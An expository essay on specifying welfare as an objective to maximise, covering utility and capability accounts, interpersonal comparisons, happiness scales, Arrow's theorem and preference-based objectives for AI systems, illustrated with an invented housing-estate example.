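# Specifying welfare as an objective to maximise: the limits of utility and capability accounts

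## What it takes to turn welfare into an objective

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Governments, economists and, more recently, designers of AI systems often want to maximise it. To do this, they need an objective function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that they can choose the outcome with the highest number. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates states of society and recommends policies, has worked on such rules for about a century, and philosophers have argued over their foundations for longer.

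In an invented case, Ana, Ben and Cai are neighbours on a run-down housing estate. A council planner can afford either to repair the estate (Repair) or to move the residents to better flats in different parts of the city (Move). Ana has asthma, which the damp makes worse. Repairs would reduce the damp, and a new flat would have none. Moving would halve Ben's long commute. Cai lives alone and eats with Ana and Ben most evenings, but the new flats are an hour apart, so moving would end these meals.

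An optimisation problem consists of options, constraints and an objective function. The options here are Repair, Move and leaving the estate as it is (Leave). The constraints rule out some options before the planner compares them. The budget cannot cover both projects, and housing law forbids any works that would make a tenant homeless. The objective function ranks the remaining options. If S is the set of options that satisfy the constraints, and W(x) is the number the objective function assigns to option x, the planner picks the x in S with the largest W(x).

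Moral considerations can enter as constraints or as part of the objective. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, recalls the economist Clifford Hildreth's 1953 suggestion to treat states of society that are ethically unacceptable, whatever anyone prefers, as if they were unachievable, and to rank only the others. Under a constraint of this kind, if the council may move nobody against their will, no relief for Ana's lungs can outweigh Cai's refusal. If Cai's refusal is part of the objective instead, a large enough benefit to Ana will outweigh it. Manski also gives an example that combines the two approaches. A 2023 report on decarbonisation from the US National Academies treated net-zero emissions as a constraint, then set the goal of minimising cost while maximising equity, employment, health and public engagement. The committee did not work out what to do if these aims conflicted.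 Nobody can optimise on that instruction, because it names five quantities and no rate of exchange between them.

### Scores, comparisons and a rule

Turning welfare into an objective requires a score for each person in each outcome, comparisons between people, a rule for combining the scores, and a list of what counts. The list is easy to overlook. If the planner's records cover only damp, rent and travel time, Cai's evening meals cannot affect the result.

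Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, builds these demands into one framework. The analyst describes an outcome as a bundle of attributes for every person, such as income, health and leisure. A well-being measure turns each bundle into a number, and a social welfare function ranks the lists of numbers that result. Suppose the planner arrives at these:

| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest score |
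|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Move | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 3 |

A planner who adds up the scores chooses Move, while one who looks only at the worst-off person chooses Repair. The scores don't determine which rule is right, and Adler calls the choice an ethical one. Software designers face this choice too. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of communication strategies in generative AI tools, models welfare across users with a single parameter for aversion to inequality. When the parameter is zero, the objective is the sum of the users' utilities; as the parameter grows without limit, only the worst-off user counts.

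It also matters what kind of number a score is. Here are two ways of scoring Ana's options:

- Leave 4, Repair 5, Move 8
- Leave 1, Repair 2, Move 3

An ordinal scale carries only the ranking, so on that scale the two lines contain the same information. A cardinal scale also carries the relative size of differences, and on that scale the lines conflict, because the step from Repair to Move is three times the step from Leave to Repair in the upper line and equal to it in the lower line. Even on a cardinal scale, the choice of zero and unit is left open, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units to measure the same temperatures. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, also compares well-being to physical quantities, arguing that many scales represent the same facts about a person's well-being and that none of them is special.

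That freedom is harmless with one person but causes trouble with three. Doubling Cai's scores gives 12 for Repair and 6 for Move, without changing Cai's ranking or the proportions between Cai's gains and losses. But the sums are now 23 for Repair and 22 for Move, so the adding planner switches to Repair. The lowest scores are now 5 under Repair and 6 under Move, so the planner who looks to the worst-off switches to Move. Both verdicts have reversed although no fact about any one resident has changed. According to Adler, a ranking of outcomes should not depend on which of two measures the analyst picks when both contain the same information.

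To set Cai's unit relative to Ana's, the planner needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off, or gains more, than another. Cardinal scores do not supply it. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) makes this point about households that export electricity to the grid. Exporting two extra kilowatts is better for a given household than exporting one, but that does not imply that a kilowatt is worth the same to the household next door.

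MacKay's *Efficiency and Wellbeing* shows that money can help compare benefits to one person but fails as a common unit across people. Someone who would pay $5,000 for a park near home and $50 for a dog run in the same place is very probably better off with the park. Now suppose a city must choose between two neighbourhoods for the park. Residents of the rich one would pay $10,000 each on average, and residents of the poor one $500. The rich may want the park more, but it is more likely that they just have more money, and we can't tell which from these figures.

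The comparisons a planner accepts between people also limit which rules the planner can use. Adding up utilities requires comparing the size of people's gains, while focusing on the worst-off requires comparing their levels of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that a planner who can compare gains but not levels, and who accepts the economist Kenneth Arrow's other conditions on collective choice, must follow the utilitarian rule of adding. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) applies this point to automated systems that serve many agents, where the form of the objective depends on the engineers' assumptions about comparisons as well as the principles they adopt.

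### What the score measures

Philosophers have offered three main families of answer to the question of what makes a life go well.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists of experiences, with pleasant ones making a life go better and unpleasant ones making it go worse. MacKay reports three legal scholars' argument that people encounter life only through thoughts, feelings and perceptions, so only the quality of those experiences could matter to how a life goes. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) gives the counterexample of a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only thing that is. His example counts against the claim that only happiness matters, which a hedonist objective requires.

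On the preference-satisfaction theory, the usual one in economics, people are better off when they get what they prefer, and the stronger the preference, the greater the benefit. The theory allows for differences between people and gives analysts something to observe. MacKay collects counterexamples. A person buys a mountain bike and finds the sport exhausting and frightening. A smoker satisfies an unwanted craving. Someone raised in a closed religious community wants only the narrow role it offers. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone wishes for a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but the well-wisher never hears of it and seems no better off. Defenders reply by "laundering" preferences, counting only those that are informed, endorsed, about one's own life and free of oppression. This handles the counterexamples, but critics suspect that the filter merely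 picks out the conditions under which people want what is good for them anyway.

Objective-list theories name certain goods, typically including friendship, health and knowledge, that improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Cai's evenings would count on such a list even if Cai did not value them. The obvious worry is that friendship may not benefit someone who does not care about it at all. A planner would also have to settle who writes the list.

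Economists use the word "utility" for the score under more than one of these theories, and Sen shows how that misleads. Suppose a person prefers this year's basket of goods to last year's, and would have preferred it last year too, but now gets less enjoyment from any given basket. The person's utility has risen if it represents preference, but may have fallen if it represents experience.

### What counts at all

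Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be judged only by the welfare of the individuals in them. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, give an example of what this excludes. If people cared only about their own incomes, and the political regime made no difference to incomes, a welfarist would have no reason to consider whether they lived in a democracy or a dictatorship. In the housing case, suppose that the council could carry out Move either after a residents' ballot or by simple order, and that all three residents would end up with the same scores either way. A welfarist must call the two outcomes equally good. Usually the order would cause resentment and the scores would reflect it, so the disagreement between welfarists and their critics matters only when the scores do not differ. Backhouse and colleagues argue that economists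 have seldom kept to welfarism when dealing with real policy, and have also given weight to equality, rights and the way an outcome comes about.

The Pareto principle is the least disputed part of welfarism. It says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, that outcome is socially better. A stronger version requires only that someone gains and nobody loses. The principle needs no comparisons between people, which explains much of its appeal to economists, but it settles few policy choices because most policies have losers. If all three residents prefer Repair to Leave, then Repair is better than Leave. But Cai loses from Move while Ana and Ben gain, so the principle gives no ranking there. Economists therefore often use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. As MacKay objects, the test does not require the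 winners to pay, so Cai could still end up worse off.

The Pareto principle rests on dominance reasoning, which holds that an option with more of one valuable thing and no less of any other is better. This reasoning is sound whatever the valuable things are, but it makes the Pareto principle uncontroversial only if they are exactly individual utilities, and Sen denies that they are.

Sen's alternative starts from functionings, which are things a person actually does or is, such as being nourished or taking part in community life. A capability is the person's real freedom to achieve functionings, and the capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to that person. Having a capability requires more than formal freedom. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because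 the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

Sen distinguishes functioning from capability with the example of two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is too poor to eat, while the other has chosen not to eat for religious reasons. A nourishment score treats them alike, but only the second is fasting, because fasting requires the option of eating. Sen (1987) argues in *Freedom of Choice* that if the food the faster was declining were taken away, the faster would lose something real despite eating no less than before. Standard consumer theory cannot account for this loss because it values a set of options by its best item. Sen's remedy is to describe the functioning more fully, so that choosing x when y was available differs from doing x with no alternative. Ranking whole capability sets is much harder.

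### Three claims that people run together

Talk of maximising welfare usually bundles a claim about structure, a claim about knowledge and a claim about duty. They need separate defences.

The claim about structure is that welfare has an order, and perhaps relative distances, that numbers can represent. Representation theorems, which state the conditions under which numbers can stand for a person's preferences, bear only on this claim. Accepting the claim doesn't require believing that units of welfare exist in people's minds. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* rebuilds the theory of aggregation using the welfare properties that numbers represent instead of the numbers themselves.

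The claim about knowledge is that someone can find out what the numbers are. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* (Baujard 2022) describes the standard way this goes wrong, in which an analyst defends one notion of well-being, x, on philosophical grounds but measures something else, y, for practical reasons. If x and y diverge, a policy can raise y while lowering x, and the analyst will recommend it in the name of well-being. A planner who scores flats by damp and floor area is measuring a y, and in Cai's case it differs from x. Precise measures can also mislead. Sen took World Bank figures for national income per head in China and India and used the published growth rates to work backwards from 1982. The results implied that India had been far richer than China in 1960, which no account of the period supports. Life expectancy, at sixty-seven years in China and fifty-five in India,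 was a cruder statistic but a better guide to how people lived.

The claim about duty, that a planner ought to choose whatever scores highest, is a value judgement that no fact about measurement establishes. The economist Paul Samuelson left that judgement to society. Manski observes that society has rarely made it, so economists make up their own welfare functions and sometimes pick the ones that justify policies they already favour.

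A person can accept the claim about structure, and even the claim about knowledge, and still reject the claim about duty. Suppose the council once promised its tenants in writing that it would move nobody without their agreement. Cai's lawyer could accept every figure in the planner's table, and that the sum favours Move, but maintain that the council must keep its word. The figures would still be useful because, as Nebel points out, one can count a better distribution of welfare as one reason for an option without thinking that welfare is all that matters, or that only consequences do.

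## Measuring one person's welfare by utility

The planner's table listed 5 for Ana under Repair and 8 under Move, but not where the numbers came from. Economists usually derive such numbers from preferences by finding out what a person would choose, then looking for a scale that reproduces those choices.

### From a ranking to a number

A person's ranking of a few options only needs to be complete and transitive for numbers to represent it. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers Move to Repair and Repair to Leave also prefers Move to Leave. The planner can then order the options from worst to best and give them any rising numbers, so the scale is ordinal.

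When options vary continuously, economists add a third condition, continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose Ana ranks flats by damp and considers floor area only to break ties, so that no amount of extra space would make up for slightly more damp. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it if damp and area can take any value. Each level of damp would need its own interval of numbers to cover flats of different areas, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would contain at least one fraction. But there are only as many fractions as whole numbers, and a continuous scale of damp has more levels than that, so the levels cannot all have their own interval.

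None of this yields a cardinal scale. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained one by having people rank lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
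- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of ending up with some third outcome C instead.

If a person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a × u + b, where a is positive.

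To find Ana's utilities, the planner sets u(Leave) = 0 for her worst option and u(Move) = 1 for her best. The planner then offers her a choice between Repair for certain and a gamble that gives Move with probability p and Leave otherwise. Ana takes the gamble when p is high and Repair when p is low. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.25. Repair and the gamble must then have the same expected utility, so u(Repair) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25.

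The planner could have chosen numbers other than 0 and 1. Multiplying every score by 4 and adding 4 gives Leave 4, Repair 5 and Move 8, and the gamble is now worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, still the same as Repair. Squaring these scores gives 16, 25 and 64, which keeps the order but makes the gamble worth 28 and Repair only 25. The scores 1, 2 and 3 also fail, because they would make Ana indifferent at p = 0.5 instead of 0.25. So the planner can use a choice between gambles to decide between two scales that rank the outcomes identically.

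### Whether utility measures welfare

Suppose instead that Ana takes the gamble only when the chance of Move is at least 70%. Repair now scores 0.7. Repair might give Ana most of the benefit that Move would, or it might help rather little but Ana hates gambling with a home. She makes the same choice in both cases, so Repair's utility is 0.7 in both.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised this difficulty against the economist John Harsanyi, who had proved a theorem about adding up people's utilities and took it to support utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, restates their objection in terms of scales. If Ana's preferences track what is good for Ana, utility and welfare must put the outcomes in the same order, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree on the relative size of the differences. For example, Ana's welfare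 in three outcomes could be 16, 25 and 64 while Ana's utility is 4, 5 and 8. Ana doesn't maximise the expectation of the squared numbers, but the objection is that welfare need not be a quantity whose expectation Ana maximises.

Harsanyi read utility as strength of preference. On this view, what people will risk to get something shows how much it matters to them, so Ana's reluctance to gamble away Repair is evidence of how much Repair matters to her. Harsanyi also replied that someone who ranks policies by a sum of utilities, but refuses to call those utilities welfare, is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but defends Harsanyi's practice on other grounds.

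Greaves compares the dispute to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big as another needs a door twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Ordinary talk about size settles which package is bigger, but not which of these measures is meant. Greaves thinks talk of well-being before decision theory was probably indeterminate in the same way, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise by tying it to choices under risk.

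There are other possible ways to fix the scale. A hedonist could count the smallest steps between levels of happiness, or use whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. An analyst could split a life into dimensions such as health and housing and look for a scale on which their contributions add up, but this fails if the value of one dimension depends on another. Greaves finds difficulties with all of these. Still, the argument shows at most that the planner may use the gambling scale. It gives no independent reason to think a cautious person gains less from moving than a bold one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that one reply, from the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it closes this gap in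 the argument.

Attitudes to risk affect only the spacing of the scores, but mistakes can put them in the wrong order. Suppose Ana turns down Move because a neighbour wrongly said that the new flats are damp. Her preferences may satisfy every axiom, and the utility function may represent them perfectly, but it would still rank her welfare wrongly. This is possible because the axioms concern only how preferences fit together, not whether the beliefs behind them are true. MacKay adds that the preference theory seems to get the explanation backwards. People usually want things because they think them good, so wanting something looks more like evidence that it is good than what makes it good.

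In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen identified another gap by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Suppose Ben votes for Repair so that Cai can keep the evening meals. If the thought of Cai eating alone would make Ben miserable, the vote expresses sympathy, and Repair may be better for Ben. But Ben may expect a better life under Move, with half the commute and no lasting regret, and vote for Repair anyway because breaking up the group seems wrong. Sen calls this commitment, which means knowingly choosing an option that is worse for oneself than another available one. A planner who infers welfare from votes will still record Repair as better for Ben, and will count Cai's interest twice, once in Cai's own score and once in Ben's.

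Laundering preferences, which means counting only informed ones, would correct Ana's mistake about the damp. MacKay notes that governments can also bring people's actual preferences closer to informed ones, for instance by requiring sellers to disclose what they know and giving all children a broad education. But information does not help with Ben, who knows all the facts and still votes for Repair, and it may do little for people whose wants have shrunk to fit their options. For Ben, the planner needs a second filter that keeps only self-regarding preferences. A survey could ask what Repair is worth to Ben leaving Cai's interests aside, but Ben eats at the same table, and it is hard to say how much of the value of those meals is Ben's own. Each filter also moves the measure further from what Ben and Ana actually choose. The preference theory was attractive mainly because choices can be observed,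 and a planner who has to estimate what people would want if they were informed and thinking only of themselves loses most of that advantage.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness is easy to accept when the options are three flats, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Someone must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think hard about it and find neither option better.

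The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed the small-improvement argument, which tests whether staying and emigrating are exactly equal. If the job abroad paid £100 a year more, emigrating would be better than it was before. Had the two options been equal, emigrating would now also be better than staying. But it seems absurd that £100 should decide between poverty and political freedom, and the person still finds neither option better. So the options were not equal. For Raz, this pattern is the mark of incommensurability. Chang has proposed that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

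One objection is that one of the lives would be better, but the person doesn't know which. This is plausible for emigration, where so much is uncertain. Chang replies with cases where ignorance is much less likely, such as comparing the taste of coffee and tea after drinking both. A slightly more fragrant coffee may taste better than the first coffee without tasting better than the tea. Broome has a different explanation, that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and that these pairs are borderline cases.

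Which of these explanations is right matters to a planner. If the trouble is ignorance, there is a correct number and more research might find it. If the options are incommensurable or on a par, there is no correct number, and if the relation between them is vague, no single number is the correct one. Observing people's choices won't show which explanation is right, because people choose when they have to, and an observer who treats every choice as a preference will record a complete ranking even if their preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

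A single utility function cannot represent an incomplete ranking. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the function would add a verdict that the person never reached. A set of functions can leave the gap open. Suppose the emigrant has one way of scoring lives that stresses freedom and another that stresses security:

| | Stressing freedom | Stressing security |
|---|---|---|
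| Stay | 6 | 4 |
| Emigrate | 4 | 6 |
| Emigrate with £100 more | 4.1 | 6.1 |

One option counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. The better-paid emigration ranks above the ordinary one in both columns. Staying ranks above each of them in one column and below it in the other, so it remains unranked against either.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that some set of von Neumann–Morgenstern functions represents preferences over lotteries in this way if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the possible prizes meet a technical condition. Any finite list of prizes meets that condition. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, much as a single utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

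A maximiser can still use the set to reject any option if another scores higher on every function. Here that eliminates the ordinary emigration but leaves two options. If a planner averaged the two columns, the better-paid emigration would win by 5.1 to 5. But the equal weights would be the planner's choice, not the person's, and £100 would have settled the question after all. Decision theorists dispute whether people who leave options unranked in this way can be exploited through a series of trades.

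### Asking people how satisfied they are

A government can ask people to rate their lives instead of inferring their welfare from their choices. A common survey question asks how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers can conflict with people's preferences. Ben may vote for Repair and then report lower satisfaction than he would have under Move, as we would expect if he voted out of commitment.

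The UK Treasury turns these answers into a unit for policy. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the Treasury values it at £13,000 in its guidance, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the government already gives to a year of life in good health, and the high figure comes from research on how income affects life satisfaction.

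Suppose that a year after the council's decision the three residents would answer like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Move | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |

Move is ahead by one point for that year, or one WELLBY, so its advantage is worth £13,000 before costs. The calculation treats Cai's fall from 5 to 3 as equal in size to Ana's rise from 5 to 7, which assumes that the steps of the scale are equal and mean the same for everyone.

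HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the government's main appraisal manual, sets out when and how officials may use evidence on wellbeing in assessing public spending. The latest edition of the manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), defines the social value of a proposal by its effects on people's wellbeing and recommends putting these effects into pounds where possible. But it also tells officials not to choose on benefit-cost ratios alone, and to weigh risks, distribution and benefits that have no money value. So the WELLBY is one official input among several, and the Treasury does not ask departments to maximise it. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. She pointed to the 2021 document and offered a meeting with a minister, but did not commit to an update (Westminster Brief,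 *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

The assumption of equal steps has drawn the most serious technical criticism. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, accept for the sake of argument that everybody answers honestly and uses the categories in the same way. They then ask whether the answers can show that one group is happier on average than another. In one of their examples, two groups answer a three-category question:

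| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. To estimate averages, researchers often assume that happiness is continuous, that it follows a bell curve in each group, and that people change their answer when their happiness crosses fixed thresholds. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the estimated average is 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The estimated spread is also wider for B, so B has more people at the very bottom as well as at the top.

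But Bond and Lang argue that happiness is ordinal, so any increasing transformation of the scale fits the answers equally well. One of their transformations replaces each person's happiness X with −e^(−cX), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the unhappy end of the scale and compresses the happy end. With c = 2, the averages become about −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B, so A is now happier. If B had combined the higher average with the narrower spread, the opposite transformation, which stretches the happy end, would have reversed the ranking. The ranking is safe from reversal only when the two spreads are exactly equal, which essentially never happens with real data. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without assuming the shape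 of the curve.

One of their cases, Moving to Opportunity, is close to the council's problem. This American experiment gave families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers to move to better-off ones. Whether it made them happier depends on the assumed shape of the happiness distribution. Bond and Lang think there is strong evidence that it reduced symptoms of depression, and they ask why anyone with such direct measures would prefer the happiness scale. They also allow that researchers might agree on which shapes are plausible. Analysts would then have to explain why the two populations differ so much if they assumed one shape to show that economic growth makes Americans happier and the opposite shape to show that the vouchers made families unhappier.

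Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research*, reply with a test of when a result can be reversed. The analyst splits the answers at every point on the scale and checks whether the effect has the same sign at each split. If it does, no relabelling of the categories can reverse the result. Group B passes because more of its members are at least pretty happy and more are very happy. Bond and Lang's reversal relies on differences that the survey did not record among people who all answered "not too happy". Kaiser and Vendrik regard such reversals as speculative.

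The reply shows that many findings about whether something raises or lowers satisfaction still hold. The WELLBY requires more than that, because it trades one person's gain against another's loss. The residents' answers fail the test because Move raises Ana above 5 but drops Cai below it. If each step below 5 matters twice as much as a step above it, Cai loses 4 while Ana and Ben gain 3 between them, so Repair ranks higher. Kaiser and Vendrik also derive limits on how far relabelling can change the ratio of two effects, which is closer to what the Treasury would need. But choosing a single ratio within those limits still requires a judgement about how much worse it is to fall from 5 to 3 than from 7 to 5.

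### Preferences as an objective for AI systems

Developers of AI systems have largely adopted the preference approach, often with "reward" in place of "utility". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting outlook preferentist and break it into four theses:

1. Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
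3. An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

The first thesis usually takes the form of a statistical model called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximisation. The model can therefore be used to infer differences in utility from how often a person chooses each option. With β = 1, choosing one option over another 90% of the time implies a utility gap of about 2.2, and choosing it 99% of the time implies a gap of about 4.6. But consistent choice may show only that the options are easy to tell apart. Almost everybody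 would take £2 over £1 every time, though the extra pound would hardly change their lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are not random noise. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains and misjudge small probabilities, and a model that treats such patterns as noise will mistake some of them for preferences. Observing behaviour can't correct this by itself, since the same choices fit both a person who pursues certain goals fairly well and a person who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives some basis for guessing where the errors lie. A reward function that adds up a score for each moment also can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier.

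The paper disputes the second thesis, arguing that rationality does not require complete preferences and that maximising expected utility is often computationally infeasible. A system with a complete ranking may steer people towards freedom or security before they have decided which matters more.

The paper objects to the third thesis because one person's preferences change over time and can conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which of them a system should satisfy. The fourth thesis does not specify which kind of preference developers should combine. The paper distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare, preferences all things considered, and the preferences that a training method happens to elicit. Users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but still think, all things considered, that it should not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,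 a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, typically on how well they follow instructions or avoid harm, and the system learns to produce the kind they rate higher. So the "utility" that the system learns to maximise need not represent the raters' welfare, or even what they would want for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For general-purpose assistants, they propose aiming instead for the standards that people would accept for a good assistant. Such an assistant would help the would-be emigrant understand both lives without pretending to know which was better. This avoids inventing a number where the person has none, but developers still need to know the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest some and leave the definitive list to society.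 They also admit that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

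## Combining many people's welfare into one number

A planner with a perfect measure of each resident's welfare would still have three sets of numbers and only one decision to make. Suppose some time has passed since the first survey. Ben has taken a job next to the estate, so moving would now lengthen the commute, and a new bus route means that Cai would lose less from a move than before. The residents' utilities are now:

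| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 120 |
| Move | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 108 |

The sum favours Move. The worst-off rule, which ranks options by their lowest score, favours Repair, and so does the product. Repair also wins a vote, because Ben and Cai both prefer it.

A planner who adds the scores assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone. The residents' preferences can't establish this, because they don't fix the unit or zero of each person's scale. If the planner triples Ben's scores to 18 and 9, the new scores represent the same preferences, but the sums become 27 for Repair and 22 for Move. To rely on the original sums, the planner has to claim that Ana's gain of 5 from moving really is bigger than Ben's loss of 3 and Cai's loss of 1 combined.

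The worst-off rule requires no such claim about gains, but it does require the claim that Ben under Move is worse off than Ana under Repair. If the planner subtracted 2 from both of Ana's scores, the lowest score would be 2 under Repair and 3 under Move, and the rule would select Move instead.

Tripling Ben's scores doesn't change how the product rule ranks the options, because it triples both products. But the ranking can depend on where each person's zero is. Adding 1 to both of Ben's scores gives 140 for Repair and 144 for Move. The mathematician John Nash used the product to analyse bargaining, where the natural zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree. The planner would need a similar zero, such as each resident's position if the council did nothing.

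A majority vote uses only rankings, so rescaling can't affect it. The drawback is that Ana's gain of 5 counts for no more than Cai's loss of 1, and the same would be true of a gain of 500.

### Arrow's theorem

Rankings are also the easiest information to collect, but majority voting can break down as soon as there are three options. Suppose a grant would let the council demolish the estate and rebuild it, with the residents in temporary housing for two years (Rebuild):

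| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Move | Rebuild | Repair |
| Ben | Repair | Move | Rebuild |
| Cai | Rebuild | Repair | Move |

Repair beats Move by two votes to one, Move beats Rebuild, and Rebuild beats Repair. Whichever option the council picks, a majority prefers another. If the council votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

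In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that he thought a rule should meet, in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
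- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how people rank x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting fails to give an ordering. The Borda count, which awards points by position, always gives one but violates independence. With 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, the three options above tie on 6 points each. If Ana then decides that Rebuild is the worst, Repair rises to 7 while Move stays at 6, although nobody has changed how they rank Repair against Move. People can also gain by lying under such rules. If Rebuild really were Ana's last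 choice, she could rank Repair last instead and turn Repair's win into a three-way tie.

One solution is to stop requiring the rule to work for every set of rankings. If the options lie along a single line, such as cost, and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, majority voting among an odd number of people never cycles. But Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that cycles are most likely in questions of distribution. When people divide a cake and each wants the biggest slice, some majority can always gain by taking from the rest.

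Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings of the options, which don't show how strongly Ana prefers Move or whether she is worse off than Ben. Arrow's conditions together also prevent the rule from using what the options involve to make up for this missing information. If two residents want to take £100 from the third, the pattern of preferences is the same whether the third is the richest or the poorest, and Sen notes that a rule satisfying Arrow's conditions has to treat the two cases alike.

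Cardinal utility alone doesn't help, as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Without comparisons between people, the gap between Ana's scores for Repair and Move can only be measured against another gap on her own scale, such as the one between Move and Rebuild. That measurement would involve a third option, which independence forbids.

### What comparisons between people make possible

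Sen's way out was to let the rule use comparisons between people. In his framework, the planner first decides which comparisons are meaningful. Two tables of scores then contain the same information if they agree on all of those comparisons, and the rule must give the same verdict for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main cases:

| What the planner can compare across people | Changes to the scores that must not alter the verdict | Rules this allows |
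|---|---|---|
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Worst-off rule |
| Gains | A common change of unit, with a separate shift of zero for each person | Sum |
| Levels and gains | A common change of unit and a common shift of zero | Worst-off rule, sum |
| Levels, gains and distance from a meaningful zero | A common change of unit | Worst-off rule, sum, prioritarian sum |

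In each of these cases, the planner may not triple Ben's scores while leaving Ana's unchanged. All the rules in the table satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions that uses scores instead of rankings.

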